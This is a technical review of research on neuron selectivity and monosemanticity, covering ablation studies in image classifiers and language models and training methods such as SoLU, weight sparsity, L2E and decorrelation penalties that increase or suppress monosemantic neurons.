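Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied three image classifiers: a small MLP for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (1,000 classes). They scored each unit with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

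Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the other classes. The index is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active on only one class. A unit that averages 2 on dogs and 0.5 on everything else scores 0.6.

The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured the loss on test pictures. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even make a network worse.

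They also warned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features. The difference is large for monosemantic units. Suppose a unit responds only to fur, with an output of 1 on the four mammals in CIFAR-10 (cats, deer, dogs and horses) and 0 on the other six classes. Its index would be 0.5, although it responds to only one recognisable property.

Results can differ for units that are selective for a feature. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites an experiment by Ukita on units that respond to lines at a particular angle. Ablating these units in early layers harmed classification more than ablating unselective ones.

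The index would also need a small change for use on a language model, because it stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. This is true of ReLU but not of the GELU function in Pythia. A neuron that averaged 2 on French text and −0.1 on other text would score 1.1.

### How an average hides damage to one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that Morcos and colleagues had measured the wrong kind of damage. An average over all classes can hide a severe loss in one of them. Suppose a network recognises 100 equally common classes, and compare two units:

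| Drop in accuracy after ablation | Unit selective for waterfalls | Unselective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfalls | 40 points | 1 point |
| Each of the other 99 classes | 0 | 1 point |
| All pictures together | 0.4 points | 1 point |

Without the selective unit, the network loses much of its ability to recognise waterfalls, even though the unselective unit looks more than twice as important by overall accuracy. This loss could disappear completely from the average if the network also stopped mistaking other pictures for waterfalls. An improvement of 0.4 points on each of the other classes would reduce the overall drop to 0.004 points.

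Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Zeroing the weights of a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Overall accuracy could hardly have revealed such units, because with so many classes, even an ablation that took one class from 50.6% to zero would lower it by only 0.14 points.

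The researchers therefore scored each unit by its largest drop in accuracy on any one class. This measure has its own bias, because with 365 classes, at least one will usually show a drop even if the changes are random. Each class had 200 test pictures. If an ablation changed 4% of the answers in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the largest drop would typically be about 4 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, the largest drop was over 10 points, which is too much for noise of this size to explain. Ablating random directions, which mix all the units in a layer, also produced smaller drops on individual classes than ablating single units.

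Under the new measure, ablating more selective units did more damage. Zhou and colleagues called selectivity a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes, whereas Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, described the relationship as statistically significant but relatively weak. The correlation was about 0.22 in magnitude, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking. Barrett and colleagues noted that some highly selective units were critical for one class while many others were unimportant.

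Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class an ablation would harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction using only the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from two new copies of the network, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

In another experiment, they removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. A few units therefore carry much of the information about a class. But this result isn't evidence about selectivity, because they chose the units by their effect on accuracy.

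### Comparing neurons within one layer

Averaging over classes explains less of the original result on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. An ablation that wiped out one of them could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be easy to see. A second explanation concerns the layers. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers. Comparing units from different layers can then produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within every layer, as with these six imaginary neurons:

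| Layer | Selectivity | Rise in loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Early | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Early | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Late | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Within each layer, ablating the more selective neuron always increases loss more. Across all six neurons, however, selectivity and the increase in loss have a rank correlation of −0.54, an example of Simpson's paradox.

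Amjad and colleagues tested the explanation on small MLPs with two to four hidden layers, training 35 or 50 copies of each to average out chance differences. They ablated neurons cumulatively in order of rank, because many neurons were redundant and removing one often changed nothing. They measured selectivity as

$$\max_y \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T \mid y)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

where $T$ records whether the neuron is active, $y$ is a class, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The score is high if the neuron is active much more or much less often on one class than in general.

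When all the neurons in a network were ranked together, selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablation did, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When each layer was ranked separately, ablating the more selective neurons usually did more damage in networks with ReLU. One exception was the second layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing, where removing the least selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. Some layers also contained many neurons that were never active. These have zero selectivity and removing them does no damage, so part of the relationship may only reflect the difference between active and inactive neurons.

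Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the original study's results. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer of their larger networks separately, nearly all of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. If mixing the layers were the whole problem, the correlation within them should have been positive.

Batch normalisation may explain the rest. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, where it rescaled each unit's activations during training and made the units less selective. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with batch normalisation or with a sigmoid nonlinearity in place of ReLU. Pythia has no batch normalisation, and its GELU nonlinearity resembles ReLU, so the positive result may be the better guide to its neurons. However, that result came from networks that were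 far smaller than any language model and did a different task.

### Selective units early in training

Selective units could also matter at one stage of training and not later. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ten copies of a 50-layer ImageNet network through 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the early and middle parts, but it stayed high in the last part.

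At several points in training, the researchers removed units from one part of the network at a time, either from most to least selective or in random order. In the early and middle parts, removing the selective units did more damage early in training than later, although this was less clear in one of the three parts. The damage from random removal hardly changed over training.

Still, removing random units there did more damage than removing selective units at every epoch. Selective units were more important than random ones only in the last part of the network, which produces the classification, and they remained so throughout training.

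Ranadive and colleagues think the selective units that survive in the earlier parts of the network are left over from the first few epochs. They suggest that the network at first relies on crude shortcuts, with later layers using class information directly from earlier ones. Early and late layers had unusually similar representations during this period, which supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it. Testing whether the network needed these units to learn requires penalizing selectivity during training.

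Most of the 229 German-selective neurons in Pythia 70M also lost that role early, but L3N669 kept it and became more important as training continued. A general rule about when selective neurons matter would have to account for both cases.

### Selective neurons in language models

Early results from language models were also mixed. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in a model trained on product reviews, a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it in 2019, the effects on performance were mixed, according to Ranadive and colleagues. Amjad and colleagues describe a clearer result from the same year. Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of language and translation models by how much a classifier relied on them to identify linguistic properties. Ablating the highest-ranked neurons harmed part-of-speech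 labelling more than ablating the same number of low-ranked ones.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, provide a more direct test on MLP neurons, using words with two unrelated meanings. For "bank", they compared each neuron's activations in sentences about finance with its activations in sentences about rivers:

$$\text{sense selectivity} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

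Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation within a sense. A neuron counted as sense-selective if its score exceeded 2. It counted as sense-blind if its score was below 0.5 and its activation was above the median, which excluded dead neurons. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

The researchers ablated each group of neurons by replacing their activations at the ambiguous word with their averages over the dataset. Intact GPT-2 favoured words that fitted the correct sense 73% of the time. Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating equally many sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1.

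They also measured the change in perplexity on sentences for each sense, using 53 words and 142 neurons per group:

| Neurons ablated | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, since the damage is large and almost entirely on the expected sentences. The result for sense A is weaker, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on those sentences by a slightly larger amount, though in the opposite direction. Some of the neurons may also have scored as selective by chance. The dataset had 5 to 15 sentences per sense, and with only five, about 1.3% of neurons would pass the threshold by chance if their activations were normally distributed.

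The difference between the effects of ablating selective neurons and ablating the other groups was smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the whole distribution of predictions three to five times as much as ablating either of the other groups. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

Sense-blind neurons can still be selective for a word. Ait Hou and Hwa also searched for neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others, and found that about two thirds of these were sense-blind. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may therefore be selective for the written word. Ablating it hardly affects the choice between finance and rivers because it carries no information about that choice. The neuron could still matter for other predictions that depend on the word itself, which the experiment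 did not measure.

### Grammar neurons in Llama 3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons involved in predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They gave it unfinished sentences whose next word almost had to belong to one of these classes. They kept only sentences where the original word and ten continuations written by another model all belonged to the same class.

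They then chose neurons in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the prediction, with a method called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and averages the effect on the prediction.
2. In each layer, take the top 5% of neurons for each sentence, then the 100 that appear most often for each word class.
3. Keep a neuron only if its appearances differ significantly between word classes.

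This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. The researchers disabled all of them together and counted how often the predicted next word changed to a different class:

| Original word class | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The selected neurons clearly matter, but the experiment is a poor test of whether they matter because they are selective. Integrated gradients estimates something close to the effect of setting a neuron to zero, so the first step had already picked out neurons that the prediction depends on. By the per-layer counts, 6,623 neurons passed the first two steps, and the test for differences between word classes removed only 1,395 of them. It would be fairer to ablate those 1,395 and, separately, an equal number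 of the neurons that passed the test, because both groups contribute strongly and only one is selective.

Disabling all the neurons together also leaves it unclear whether different neurons serve different parts of speech. If some of them served only verbs, ablating those alone should change predicted verbs and leave predicted nouns intact. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not report how ablating each group separately affects each part of speech.

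Arora and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by causal attribution, which estimates each neuron's effect on the model's output, and found that about 100 were enough to control subject-verb agreement. That is very few for a general rule of grammar, which suggests that estimating effects is a more efficient way to find the neurons a behaviour depends on than searching for selective activations. Causal attribution does not test whether those neurons are also monosemantic.

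### Neurons that matter without being selective

A neuron can be essential even if its activation, taken alone, carries no information about the answer. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons and two equally common classes. The class is A when exactly one neuron is active and B when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally likely, each neuron is active on half the pictures in either class, so its selectivity is zero. Setting either neuron to zero nevertheless reduces accuracy from 100% to chance (50%).

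Other neurons matter for their effect on the output rather than for a feature they detect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation. These neurons write to the residual stream mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit. But they increase the stream's norm, so the normalisation divides everything in the stream by a larger number.

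For example, if the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it, the new length is 12.5. All the logits shrink to 80% of their previous size. With only two possible next tokens, the effect might be:

| | Neuron set to zero | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the favoured token's logit | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Probability of the favoured token | 88% | 83% |
| Loss if the favoured token is correct | 0.13 | 0.18 |
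| Loss if the other token is correct | 2.13 | 1.78 |

The neuron raises the loss slightly when the model's favoured token is correct and lowers it considerably when that token is wrong. It lowers the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Ablating the neuron would then raise the loss, even though it favours neither token and may not respond to any property of the text that a person would recognise.

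Gurnee and colleagues described neurons of this kind earlier in 2024, in a study of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2. They also found neurons that appear to switch attention heads off. Both kinds have recognisable functions, but a search that compares activations on French and English text would probably miss them.

Qin and colleagues found a more extreme case in large models, where zeroing a few critical units together ruined predictions on all kinds of text. A selectivity measure would give no reason to choose these units, because a unit that supports every prediction need not respond more to one kind of text than to another.

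*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes image classifiers in which some units matter for most classes, some matter for particular classes and some do not matter at all. Ranking units by the overall damage from ablating them tends to place the general ones higher, while ranking them by the largest drop in performance on any one class can identify the specialised ones.

### Where the damage falls and how large it is

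Selectivity places a limit on where an ablation can do damage, because setting a neuron to zero changes nothing where its output is already zero. Inside the neuron's own context, the rise in loss depends on more than its activation. For a small change, the rise on a class of text $C$ is approximately

$$\Delta L_C \approx \mathbb{E}_C\left[a_i \times \left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right)\right]$$

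where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and the factor in brackets is the amount by which a little more activation would lower the loss. Selectivity depends only on $a_i$. The other factor depends on the neuron's output weights and on how the rest of the network uses its output.

Three imaginary neurons show the difference:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on French | 2 | 2 | 2 |
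| Activation on other text | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reduction in loss per unit of activation | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in loss on French | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Rise in loss on other text | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The index separates A from C, which differ in where the damage occurs, but it doesn't separate A from B, even though the size of the damage differs 500-fold. It also ignores how strongly a neuron activates overall. A neuron that outputs 0 on everything except French has an index of 1 whether it outputs 0.002 or 2 on French.

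The size of a unit's weights seems to predict the damage from ablating it better than its selectivity does. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating units with larger weights tended to do more damage, both overall and to individual classes. Barrett and colleagues call the sum of a feature map's absolute weights one of the best signals of its importance. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between this sum and selectivity in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 networks, which helps explain why ablating selective units did not do more damage.

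In an MLP, the size of a neuron's weights is an imperfect guide to the effect of ablating it, because smaller output weights can offset larger input weights. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A measure based on input weights alone would double, even though the effect of ablation stayed the same.

The studies therefore suggest that a neuron's selectivity for a feature helps predict which inputs its ablation will affect and, in some networks, weakly predicts how strong the effect on those inputs will be. Selectivity is a poor guide to the neuron's importance for predictions in general. Duplicate neurons and self-repair can also hide the importance of a selective neuron.

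None of these experiments compares context neurons with equally active but less selective neurons from the same layer. That comparison would test more directly whether selectivity itself makes a neuron matter.

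## Training models to have more or fewer monosemantic neurons

To find out whether a network needed to learn its selective neurons, researchers have to change the training so that the network develops more or fewer of them and compare the results, because ablation cannot show this.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this with image classifiers. They took the selectivity index from the earlier ablation studies, which ranges from 0 to 1, and added it to the loss:

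$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the index averaged over the units in each layer, then over the layers. When $\alpha$ is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training makes the units less selective. A positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. If $\alpha$ is −1, a network with a cross-entropy of 1.0 and an average index of 0.3 has a total loss of 1.3, which it can lower by classifying better or by becoming less selective. The researchers left out the final layer because each of its units has to respond to one class.

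They trained 20 copies of a network at each setting:

| Network | Change in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | None |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

The penalty could move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective linear combinations they could find, and these also seemed to have become less selective.

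These networks evidently learn more class selectivity than they need. The result does not extend directly to monosemantic neurons, because the index measures selectivity for classes rather than features. For example, the penalty would hardly affect a unit that responds only to horizontal edges if such edges are about equally common in every class of picture.

### Softmax linear units

In language models, researchers at Anthropic tried to increase monosemanticity by changing the nonlinearity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they call SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the layer:

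$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The neurons now suppress one another, so a signal spread over many neurons shrinks much more than a signal concentrated in one. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns them into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with lengths of 3.8 and 1. This should make the model more likely to represent each feature with its own neuron.

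SoLU alone made the neurons seem much easier to interpret but harmed performance. The models did about as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the harm was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU restored performance, with loss within about 0.01 nats of the standard model's in most cases across models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking for a pattern in about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of neurons as interpretable with the standard nonlinearity and about 60% with SoLU.

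In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so part of the improvement may come from LayerNorm.

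LayerNorm may also have restored the superposition that SoLU was meant to discourage. It rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk becomes large again when no single neuron dominates. The model can then store some features in their own neurons and others as faint patterns across many neurons.

One of the researchers tested this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples from different activation levels. Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. He knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, but Elhage and colleagues considered the difference too large for bias to explain.

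If this is right, the interpretable neurons reveal less about the layer than they appear to. The performance results support the same suspicion, since preventing superposition raised the loss and allowing it again brought the loss back down. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that superposition is useful to the model.

In a later note, they also became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations can all concern one feature while its weaker ones concern many others. This is especially likely if the architecture encourages clean strong activations, as SoLU does. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore doesn't show that the number of monosemantic neurons increased.

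### Toy models with the same loss

In the toy models that Jermyn and colleagues trained, the learning rate changed the number of monosemantic neurons but not the loss. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases.

They used this to control the outcome of training. They started every bias at about −1, low enough that no neuron was active. Since a network with no active neurons cannot learn, they also applied weight decay, which gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons became active. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried and had a slightly lower loss than before.

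In another task, the network had to calculate the absolute difference between two sets of features. Here the more monosemantic networks had a clearly lower loss, though a negative starting bias was not always enough to produce them.

The conditions were favourable, however, because these networks had twice as many neurons as features, while language models probably have many more features than neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made their networks more monosemantic but required more computation. When they tried to reduce the computation by making the networks sparse, the loss rose considerably.

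Even the most monosemantic networks still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, roughly one for each input dimension. In the networks that Jermyn and colleagues could analyse, these neurons mainly adjusted how confident the output was. The best solution in a toy model can therefore include some neurons that respond to most features.

### Sparse weights

A more recent approach restricts the connections between neurons instead of their activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. The researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform a simple task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in standard models with comparable pretraining loss.

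They also ablated the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely impaired performance on the tasks. This is stronger evidence than finding that a circuit works in isolation, because a model could contain several circuits that each perform the same task.

A sparse model may have to be larger or train for longer to reach the same loss as a standard model, so comparing models with similar losses does not measure the disadvantage of sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes weight-sparse transformers as keeping only some language modelling capability. It reports that a substantial fraction of their individual nonzero weights have a meaning people can recognise, far more than in standard models. One of its comparisons is with Pythia 70M.

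Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but their neurons are not necessarily monosemantic. A neuron with only three inputs could still respond to three unrelated features. The sparse models are still good for ablation experiments, because a neuron with few connections has fewer ways to affect the output.

### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Other researchers have tried to make models less monosemantic, on the theory that monosemantic neurons limit large models' performance. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) compare these neurons to rote memorisation, which helps with easy questions but interferes with harder ones. Part of their evidence is that ablating one context neuron had a much smaller effect in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 70M, but this difference has several other possible explanations.

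Their method extends an earlier one for fine-tuning models with up to 88 million parameters. Both use the same monosemanticity score, which they calculate for each activation $z$ of a neuron:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ and $S^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation. The score is high when the activation is unusually far from its mean. The score is quick to update during training and needs no labelled text.

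What it measures is rarity. If a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest, its score when active is $(1-p)/p$, whatever those tokens have in common:

| Imaginary neuron | Share of tokens on which it is active | Score when active | Score when inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to French | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |
| Responds to dice and to poetry | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |
| Responds only to English | 90% | 0.11 | 9 |

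The neuron for dice and poetry is polysemantic but scores the same as the French neuron. The English neuron is monosemantic, yet it scores highly only when inactive.

Wang and colleagues checked the score on neurons that sparse probes had selected in Pythia, and found that it was much higher on text with the neuron's feature than on other text. Their datasets have nine classes, and if the classes were equally common, any neuron active on exactly one would score 8 on that class and 0.125 on the others. A good probe result therefore almost guarantees the difference, which makes the check less informative than it seems.

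To suppress the highest-scoring activations, the earlier method relied on the neurons already being well trained, which is not true at the start of pretraining. Applied to pretraining, it lowered average accuracy by 4% to 16% when the prompts contained no solved examples. The new method, L2E, instead adds a penalty to the loss for each selected activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MS} = \log\,(z - \bar z)^2$$

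This pushes the activation towards the neuron's average. L2E selects about 2% of activations, using a threshold that rises when it selects too many and falls when it selects too few. L2E added 1.5% to the largest model's training time, compared with 27% for the earlier method.

Wang and colleagues chose 2% by estimating how often the penalty would apply to the wrong activations. They assigned each neuron a main feature, whichever of the nine labels it scored highest on, and measured the share of selected activations that occurred on text without that feature. This error rate depended heavily on the labels. With 1% of activations selected in the smallest model, it was 5.2% for natural languages but 67% for programming languages.

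### What the penalty acts on

Wang and colleagues write that a layer of Pythia 2.8B has 5,242,880 neurons, but in the sense used here it has 10,240. Their figure equals 10,240 neurons multiplied by 512 token positions, or the 2,560 coordinates of the residual stream multiplied by 2,048 positions. It probably refers to residual stream coordinates, because they apply the penalty to the output of each transformer block, which is the residual stream.

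In either case, they count each unit once per position, so "2% of neurons" means 2% of activations. If the units are residual-stream coordinates, the experiment also provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

### The measured gains

The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia from the beginning, for a tenth of the usual number of steps, and applied L2E to the two middle layers. They compared the results with standard training and with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training, in this case 20% of them. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three tests of science and common sense:

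| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Standard | Dropout | L2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| Pythia 70M | 5 | 39.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 0 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 5 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 44.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 5 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.1 |

L2E improves on standard training in every row, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points due to the limited number of test questions, not counting variation between training runs.

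ARC-Challenge, the hardest of the three tests, is also a poor measure of these models' ability, because every model in the table scored below 25% on it, about what guessing would give. On the easier version of the test, where the models clearly did better than guessing, L2E lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that suppressing monosemantic neurons helps with hard tasks and harms easy ones, but the results are weaker support for this because the models could not do the hard task.

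Dropout is a useful comparison because it tests whether any disturbance during training would help. A closer control would apply the L2E penalty to the same number of randomly chosen activations. Without that control, the gains could come from discouraging extreme values in general. Results fluctuated in some of Wang and colleagues' additional tests, and they do not firmly attribute the improvements in those tests to their method.

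### The case for encouraging monosemanticity

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) had already challenged the idea behind this work, starting with the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. They measured monosemanticity indirectly, by multiplying the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias, a product Gurnee and colleagues had used as a sign of superposition. By this measure, Pythia 410M is more monosemantic than 6.9B, but 1B is less monosemantic than 1.4B. The GPT-2 family showed no consistent trend either.

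Wang and colleagues later reported that their own monosemanticity score declined steadily as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The studies may therefore disagree about the effect of size because they used different measures. A larger model could also score lower because its neurons represent finer features than the nine labels in each dataset.

Yan and colleagues then compared versions of the same model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training that makes a model favour the better of two answers. Llama models have no bias terms, so the researchers measured decorrelation in them instead. Decorrelation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations on two inputs, so it is high when different inputs produce different activation patterns. DPO increased decorrelation in Llama 2 7B.

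They next added a penalty to DPO that rewards decorrelation directly. If each row of $Z$ contains the normalised activations for one input, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{dec} = \lVert ZZ^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

which is zero when the patterns for all the inputs are at right angles. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met the criteria of three datasets. On the one concerning toxic language, the share of acceptable answers from Llama 2 7B rose from 44% with ordinary DPO to 56% with the penalty. The chat version of the model improved from 30% to 43%, but Llama 3 8B improved only from 56% to 57%, less than with a simpler penalty on the size of activations (58%).

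These gains are larger than those from L2E, but decorrelation does not measure monosemanticity, because it does not depend on whether activation patterns line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations are (1, 0) on French text and (0, 1) on code. Each neuron responds to one feature, and the patterns are at right angles. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They are still at right angles, so the penalty is unchanged, but the second neuron now responds equally to French and code.

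Yan and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gains that does not require monosemantic neurons. DPO tends to overfit small datasets, and a penalty that keeps the activations varied may reduce this overfitting. *Beyond Interpretability* makes a related case for encouraging monosemantic features, reporting that they improved performance on tasks involving robustness. A model could improve on such tasks and still have a higher loss on ordinary text.

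### How to decide between them

The two programmes appear to reach opposite conclusions, but they differ in almost every part of the experiment:

| | Wang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Probably coordinates of the residual stream | Values inside the MLP layer |
| What the penalty changes | How far activations depart from their average | How similar the activations are on different inputs |
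| Type of training | Early pretraining | Preference training of a finished model |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on multiple-choice tests | GPT-3.5's judgement of the answers |

Both sets of results could be correct. Discouraging extreme activations might help early in pretraining, and discouraging similar activation patterns might help in preference training. The number of monosemantic neurons might not matter in either case.

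*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* uses a stricter definition, under which a unit is monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation and dividing it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Neither the rarity of an activation nor decorrelation shows whether a unit meets these two conditions.

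A decisive experiment would be to train four versions of a language model on the same data from the same starting weights. The first would have a penalty that encourages each MLP neuron to respond to a single feature, and the second would have a penalty that discourages this. The third would have a penalty of similar strength on randomly chosen neurons, and the fourth would have no added penalty. Researchers would then compare the loss on new text, both overall and within contexts such as French, over several training runs.

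Researchers would also need to measure monosemanticity independently of the penalty. Wang and colleagues cited a fall in their monosemanticity score as evidence that L2E worked, but the penalty acts on that score directly. A better test would examine each neuron's weak and strong activations on single tokens, using features that were not used in training. Ablating neurons in each version would then show whether the more monosemantic model also depends more on its individual neurons.

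The experiment should include models with different numbers of neurons, because the result may depend on how scarce neurons are. Jermyn and colleagues found that monosemanticity did not hurt performance when neurons outnumbered features, while SoLU without the extra LayerNorm made language models perform substantially worse. If scarcity explains the difference, adding neurons to each layer should reduce the penalty's effect on loss.
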